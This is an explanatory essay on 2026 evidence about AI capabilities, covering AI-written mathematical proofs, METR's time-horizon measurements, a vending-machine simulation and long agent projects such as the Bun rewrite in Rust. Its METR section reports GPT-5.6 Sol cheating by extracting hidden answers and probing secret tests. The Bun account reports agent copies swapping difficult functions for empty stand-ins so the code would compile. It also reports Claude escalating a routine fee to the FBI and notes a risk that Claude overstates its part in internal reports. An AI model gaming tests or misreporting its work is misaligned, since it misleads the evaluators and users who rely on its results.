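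The top speed grows at least in proportion to (1 − *t*)^(−(1 + δ)/2), where δ is a small positive number below 1/200. When the remaining time, 1 − *t*, shrinks by a factor of 100, this lower bound rises about tenfold.

OpenAI used an unreleased model that it described as much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It ran copies of the model as groups of agents that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. It asked some groups for a proof and others for a disproof. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's staff then moved agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and passed useful ideas between the groups. The successful group had around 10,000 agents at a time and reached its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing and checking a Lean version.

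This is a long chain of reasoning, but people chose the target and steered the search. The agents also had recent work to build on. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing a way to cause blowup with a carefully designed force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used that approach, with help from AI, to obtain a blowup for fluids without viscosity. They released their result a day before OpenAI's announcement. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

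### What mathematicians have confirmed

Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct, largely without having worked through its 166 pages. Their confidence came mostly from Lean. Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, said in Science News's *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think any human had completely verified the proof.

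Bastounis and colleagues compared the Lean code with the paper and found differences. One lemma in the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean results need *m* + 5. An estimate involving pressure also differs in form and proof. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, so its weaker lemma must have been strong enough. They argue that Lean has not checked the written proof, which therefore still needs ordinary review, but they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

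They also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text. This is a worst-case result, like the theorems about transformers, so it does not establish how often a translation of an actual paper will go wrong.

Lei and Ren claim no original contribution, but they worked through the construction over roughly 300 pages, simplified several steps and arrived at the same blowup theorem. Two specialists have therefore found the written strategy sound enough to rebuild, and they call it a major advance. Another preprint, *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026), already relies on OpenAI's theorem. None of this is formal acceptance. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* reports that the Clay Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance before it considers a prize, which OpenAI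 says it won't claim.

The main dispute is over which question the proof answers. Version "C" of the official problem statement allows an outside force, but most specialists had been working on the version without one. Howlett reports that three other mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told him that the proof settles the Clay Institute's question but leaves the most important problem about the equations unsolved.

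### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claims that would each be a major event. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. Another concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros have real part 1/2, and the claimed result is that none has a real part above 7/8. The Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", mathematics' best-known prize, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

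OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a wrong sign that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised another 14 to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

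Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it counts only the errors found by then. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but thought some of the rest would contain errors, possibly serious ones. The evidence for the formalised results is much stronger, if their Lean statements match the manuscripts' claims. The usual review of the others has barely begun, and hundreds of papers are a lot of work for the few people who can read each one.

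Readability is a separate problem. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at cited other authors better than he was used to.

In late October OpenAI announced three more results and published proofs of two. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about rotating a thin needle in a small space, to any number of dimensions. The other refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the refutation has a Lean proof, and that two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis are examining it but stress that their involvement does not certify it. OpenAI withheld the third result, a 1,147-page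 proof that the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics rests on sound mathematics. A committee of five physicists first wants to be convinced that the proof is correct, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Until outsiders can read the proof, OpenAI's claim shows little about what the model can do.

### Problems, theories and costs

Mathematicians decide which questions are worth asking as well as proving theorems, and it is unclear whether models can do this too. People chose the Navier–Stokes problem. Several mathematicians suspect that the model itself posed some of the questions in the October manuscripts, because these were so specific or went against what experts believed, but OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If they are right, the model can find new questions as well as answers, but the number of solved problems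 would be less impressive, because a system that picks its own questions can pick ones it is able to answer.

Mathematicians also value a proof for the ideas others can take from it. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. That complaint is partly about how the proof is written, and Lei and Ren have shown that people can fix the writing. Building a theory, meaning a set of concepts that makes many later problems easier, is harder to judge, because a theory's importance usually becomes clear only after years of use and the oldest of these results is a few months old.

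The amount of computation varied enormously between results. OpenAI's researchers estimated that the Navier–Stokes result took millions of dollars of computation, as Science News reports. The average result in the October release needed about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, which adds that the zeta function result was among the exceptions to the standard procedure. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems in all, so if every attempt took three hours, the total was 12,000 hours, or about 32 for each of the 372 families. That is about ten times the reported average, though still little time by the standards of human research.

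OpenAI also told *Scientific American* that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. It has not published the prompts, and Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, thinks people should treat the claim as unverified until they can repeat the work with the model. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. These doubts affect any estimate of how often the model would succeed on a problem that somebody else chose, but not the theorems that Lean has checked, because a correct proof is correct however it was produced.

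## Timed tasks and the length of work a model can finish

As language models got better at exam questions, the claim that deep learning cannot plan far ahead came back as the claim that models could answer questions but could not carry out hours of work. Exams test this poorly because a question usually contains everything needed to answer it, and the model rarely has to deal with the results of its own earlier actions. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, instead measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time.

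### METR's method

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script, and takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Making a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The method has five steps:

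1. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If there are no usable times, a researcher estimates the length.
2. A language model attempts each task about eight times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results.
3. A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
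5. The lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80% are the model's 50% and 80% time horizons.

If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *p* is the chance of success and β sets how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Time horizons also differ from OpenAI Five's discount horizons, which describe how training weighted rewards, not what the system could finish.

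A task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. Its typical long task is like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Such tasks test the ability to plan far ahead, which critics doubted, though human time is only a rough guide to how many decisions a task involves.

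### A worked example

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On the original tasks, METR estimated its time horizon at 289 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. These two estimates determine the curve 1/(1 + (t/289)^β), which gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. At 80% success, (27/289)^β must equal 1/4, so β = ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.585. For a 16-hour task (960 minutes, or two working days), (960/289)^0.585 is about 2.02, so the predicted chance of success is 1/3.02, or 33%. On this curve, the model would fail about one in five half-hour tasks but complete about a third of two-day tasks.

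Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. He assumed that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, which is the constant-failure formula with minutes in place of steps. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, and the 80% time horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times as long. This was close to the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizons were 59 and 15 minutes. For Opus 4.5, the formula would give an 80% time horizon of 93 minutes instead of 27.

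| Length of task | Success on METR's curve for Opus 4.5 | Success with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | 99.8% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |

Ord later changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task. The rate fell for every model, and even faster for people, so if a person and a model had the same 50% time horizon, the person would succeed more often on very long tasks.

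A falling failure rate could mean that models which get through the early part of a task have found a good approach. It could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks of the same length, as Ord pointed out in his first paper. Models fail the hard tasks early, so most of the remaining attempts are at easy ones.

There is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ a great deal in how hard they are for a model. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that when the same model attempted the same task repeatedly, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if success depended only on the task's length and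 on luck. Many failures on long tasks therefore seem to come from something particular that the model cannot do, rather than from an accumulation of random slips.

### The trend in time horizons

In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced the original collection with 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The first five rows of the table are based on the new collection.

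| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

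The figures for Mythos come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites The Decoder and adds that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing depend on the starting date and the tasks. Kwa and colleagues estimated that time horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019. With the newer tasks, METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the original tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024.

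The length of task a model can finish would have to double about five times to go from 320 minutes to a working month of 167 hours. That would take two years and eight months if each doubling took 196 days, but less than 15 months if each took 89 days. The fastest estimate covers the shortest period and the fewest models. METR also thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so part of the apparent speed-up may come from the choice of tasks.

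The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler recalculated the results to allow for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed task lengths. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual time horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that remains untested.

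Multiplying a model's time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and found that tasks that take people two minutes were about as hard for models as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

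### The March 2026 correction

In March 2026, METR (2026) explained a mistake in how it had fitted the curves. A penalty on steep slopes had made every curve slightly too shallow, which made the 50% time horizons of the strongest models too long. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures in the table above are somewhat too high for those models.

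After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, but this figure also depended heavily on the method. When METR replaced all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the estimate fell to nine hours. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted logistic curve shallower, and a shallower curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% time horizon but nearly doubled the 80% time horizon.

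The choice of tasks mattered even more. Leaving out the tasks METR had published reduced Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had scored high on a few machine learning tasks among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the published tasks. METR suspects the drop mostly reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

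### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, which was that the model often cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested using the same software.

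The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how one counts these attempts:

- If they count as failures, METR's usual rule, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. The model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated.
- If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, but several of the most informative long tasks then have no results at all. The interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work.
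- If they count as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. This gives the model credit for work it didn't do, and is far beyond the longest task in the collection.

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

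Cheating is a more active version of the shortcuts BERT used in language tests. A model needs some software skill to cheat, but cheating is weak evidence of whether it could have completed the long task.

METR's next update was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November 2026 by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

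### Running a simulated business

Unlike a software task, which ends when the program works, running a business has no end point, and a bad decision can cause trouble weeks later. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the start-up Andon Labs, tests language models on this kind of work. The model runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, fill the machine and set prices. Each decision is simple, but a full run involves more than 20 million tokens.

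Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model failed badly in some runs, and Claude's worst run ended with less than the initial $500. These failures often began with a small mistake, such as treating an order as delivered when it was still on its way. In one run, Claude then tried to close the business as a failure, and when the daily fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a crime.

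Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's context window filled up, so running out of memory was probably not the cause. The models rarely recovered once they had gone off course, which is the situation where the compounding-error argument is strongest.

The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and later ones have done much better. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned the same $500 into about $8,000 on average in a revised version of the test that lasts a simulated year. But an average can hide occasional disasters, and the customers and suppliers are still simulated.

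### Clear tasks and messy ones

The most common objection to time horizons is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. A program has to be able to score them, and each task comes with complete instructions. Reinforcement learning works best under the same conditions, so models may have improved faster on tasks of this kind than on others. METR found that models performed substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

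Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but results on both improved at similar rates. This is some evidence against a plateau on messy work, though even the messiest tasks were scored automatically.

The November tasks also tested judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are better tests of open-ended work, although the results depend on the markers' opinions.

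Time horizons in other fields can be very different. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to subjects including self-driving and computer use, with less detailed data. According to METR's later note on the method's limitations (2026), time horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because the models were bad at interpreting the screen. The method may not work at all for some collections of tasks. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model would succeed.

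Even within software, the length of a time horizon depends heavily on whose time METR measures. The people it hires don't know the code beforehand. On a small set of real changes to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers, so eight hours of a contractor's work would take a maintainer between 27 and 96 minutes. An eight-hour time horizon is therefore closer to a day's work for a new freelancer than for an experienced employee. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is even wider on real projects inside AI companies.

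### Few long tasks

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as contrived and the human sample as very small and biased. The criticism of the sample is most serious for the longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January collection that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. Noise in the task lengths also tends to make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because tasks whose lengths METR overestimated are more likely to end up in that group. METR says one rough adjustment for this would lower Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25–40%, but stresses that the adjustment is uncertain.

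Having few tasks also makes the results easier to manipulate. The forum post *how to game the metr plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could raise its model's time horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between competing models, but a much weaker explanation for the rise from 3.5 minutes to several hours, which happened over several years and across several companies' models.

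### Reliability

Marcus has objected that a 50% success rate is little evidence of reliability. An employee who failed at half their tasks would soon lose the job, and for some work even 98% is too low. The 80% figures support his point. Opus 4.5's 80% time horizon was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon, and in the original study the 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter as long as the 50% ones.

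Nobody knows the time horizons at 99%. METR estimates that measuring them would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks or the marking. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% time horizon would come out as zero. Extending the curves can't replace these measurements, because the result depends heavily on which curve is used. For Opus 4.5, METR's curve gives a 99% time horizon of about seven seconds, while a constant failure rate gives about four minutes. The curve that Ord now slightly prefers generally gives one-twentieth of METR's figure.

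The best reply to Marcus is that reliability has been improving too. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% time horizons doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as 50% time horizons. Opus 4.5's 80% time horizon was about 3.4 doublings shorter than its 50% one, equivalent to nearly two years of growth at that rate. People also failed often, succeeding in only 286 of 558 attempts at the two collections of longer tasks, though METR says many of the failures happened for reasons unrelated to ability.

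A 50% success rate is more useful when results are easy to check. If a program can test the result, as it can on METR's tasks, a user can discard the failures and try again, though this helps less when a model fails at the same task every time. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, a model that succeeds half the time saves little time. Models can often carry out hours of work on well-specified software tasks, so the claim that they cannot is wrong for those tasks. Time horizons are much weaker evidence that people can leave a model to do such work unchecked.

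## Records of models at work on long projects

Unlike METR's tasks, real projects often have unclear goals, and other people have to accept the result or maintain it for years. Records of such projects can reveal weaknesses that a test misses. But the writers choose which projects to write about, and they often work for the company that makes the model.

### Rewriting Bun

Bun is a popular program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused many leaks and crashes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he used copies of Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. The work took 11 days and had four stages:

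1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express common patterns from the Zig code in Rust. Claude wrote this up as a guide for the other copies.
2. After a trial on three files, the copies translated all 1,448. One copy wrote each new file, two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and another made corrections.
3. None of the new code worked yet. The copies divided up about 16,000 errors found by the Rust compiler and fixed them.
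4. They ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures until every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation itself at about two days, so most of the project's time went on getting the translated code to work.

Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading their output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. At first, copies kept undoing each other's work with version-control commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, they replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

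The tests made almost 1.4 million checks on one version of Linux, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. Even so, he lists 19 faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. One came from a temporary number that a copy had left in the code. It cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some users' projects exceeded the new limit.

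The programmer Willison (2026) independently checked part of this account. He searched the files of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files from the new Bun. Many people were therefore already running the new Bun in July, although its separate release was only a preview. Ordinary use is good evidence that the program works, but it takes longer to learn how easy the code is to maintain.

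Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or roughly 6,000 working hours in total. The project still isn't a 6,000-hour task in METR's sense, because the files averaged 370 lines and a large team could have translated many at once. The estimate is also a guess by an employee of Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

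The project also had an unusually exact goal, because the old program defined what the new one should do and the tests could check it. In 2017 Chollet said that nobody could train a model to turn a product description into a codebase. Claude started with an existing codebase, so the project doesn't disprove his claim, but it is strong evidence that models can produce a large working program under expert supervision.

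### Research without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much less exact goals, the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the training data of a model that works with tables.

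For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access. The answers were unpublished, so it could not look them up. The original authors then graded each paper as they would a conference submission. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing, all without help. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since nine of the eleven who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. People did fix one fault in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite.

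Both agents began with hypotheses similar to the authors' early ideas, but gave up on them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded it, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents could keep working for days, but they were bad at deciding how to use the time. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, though they still had time and money to start again. Neither agent spent even half of its budget for model use.

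Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions themselves, so they might have preferred their own approach. However, the AI reviewers had raised many of the same criticisms. The researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and got a similar result.

Consistent with these results, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's findings using the paper's code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. It also reports that Claude still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

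### Paid freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. The agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancers. People then compared the results with the freelancers' work and judged whether a client would accept them. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

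This is better evidence than a company's success story because it counts failures and includes human work for comparison. But it doesn't test planning alone. Many projects required the agent to judge images, video or three-dimensional models, so an agent with a good plan could fail because it couldn't see the flaws in its output. The 2.5% figure also describes agents from 2025, so it is weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026.

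### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies have far more records of this kind than anyone else because their researchers use the models every day. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

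By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. That figure measures how long agents ran, so a day spent on a useless experiment counts as much as one that leads to a discovery. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once.

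If agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 35% without an intervention. Some interventions may have been minor, such as a researcher changing a preference. But OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which are probably common in open-ended research. OpenAI says people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam took OpenAI's figures as evidence that agents could still automate only short pieces of research, and saw no real growth in the length of task they completed reliably. With newer data from OpenAI and Google, Naam later found that the tasks OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time had grown somewhat longer between June and October, but much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted.

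However, METR gives every model the same collection of tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents. OpenAI reports that they now delegate longer and higher-level tasks. If the tasks get harder as the agents improve, the success rate for tasks of a given length can stay level. Naam's figures are therefore good evidence that agents are less useful in practice than their test results suggest, but weaker evidence about how fast they are improving.

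According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic uses a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI to measure how much of its research Claude does, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, where the AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

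Anthropic's models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. If Claude tends to overstate its part in a project when it writes a report, another copy that reads the report may repeat the error. Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Raj adds in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor its main measures.

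Even if the 26% figure is correct, it does not establish how much faster the research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude also helps with much of the remaining work, so the true gain could be larger. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) says that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast.

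### Failed attempts, outside checks and comparisons

A record of one success doesn't include the number of attempts behind it. Sumner described his false starts in detail, but nobody knows how many other teams tried a similar project and gave up. The same problem affects AI-written papers that pass blind peer review. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers and announce only those that are accepted. Acceptance also depends heavily on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

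People who use the models are not reliable judges of the benefit either. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers did on their own projects. The programmers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when the tools were allowed. Those tools are now old, so the slowdown may no longer apply, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to distrust surveys that ask users how much such tools help. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it cited its earlier research and concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

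Outside reviewers can make better assessments if a company shows them its data. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes a later report on Anthropic by METR, which ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of an acceleration in late 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Its estimate is more independent than Anthropic's own ratings, but the underlying data are private, and there is no comparable company doing the same research without Claude to measure against.

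Despite these gaps, the records contain information that an automatically marked test would miss. Bun's tests missed the temporary number that limited its filenames, and people found it only when the program failed on real projects. An automatic test would probably have rewarded the research agents for running experiments correctly, even though an experienced reader could see that the experiments didn't answer the question. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* treats the difference between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting advanced AI. It mentions a real café and a shop where AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

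### Learning on the job

Several leading researchers think that models working on long projects mainly lack the ability to learn as they work. A new employee may be less useful than a language model on the first day, but remembers corrections and gradually learns how the organisation works. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can carry lessons from one session to the next only through notes or other records that the harness adds to its context.

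Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models could not serve as employees, partly because people couldn't tell them something once and expect them to remember it. When he built a small chatbot program, coding agents kept trying to replace his unusual design with the standard one from their training data. He expected fixing these and other weaknesses to take about a decade.

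Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, went further in an interview with Patel the month before. He argued that language models learn what people would say, not what happens in the world when they act, so they have no goal by which to judge their own behaviour. He wants systems that learn continually from the results of their actions. His objection is to language models rather than deep learning in general, since such a system could include a neural network.

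Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, blames poor generalisation. In November 2025 he told Patel about a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user points out the second. He compared the system he hopes to build to a very able teenager who knows little but learns each job quickly. He thinks building it will take new research, not just larger versions of current models.

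Sumner's project is some evidence that written instructions can partly substitute for learning. One new rule for the reviewers stopped the copies from using empty functions, and every copy could follow the guide from the start, which is easier than training 64 new employees. The research agents are evidence against this, because they ignored explicit instructions about exploration and page limits and never fundamentally changed their approach after the first ten hours, despite keeping a log and receiving repeated criticism.

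Better notes might have helped them, or they might have needed better judgement about which criticism mattered most. To find out which, researchers could give the same agent a series of related projects, let it keep its notes, and compare its improvement with a new employee's on the same projects. If the agent improved as quickly with fixed parameters, the case that it needs a new way of learning would be much weaker.

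## Expert surveys, forecasts and the record of past predictions

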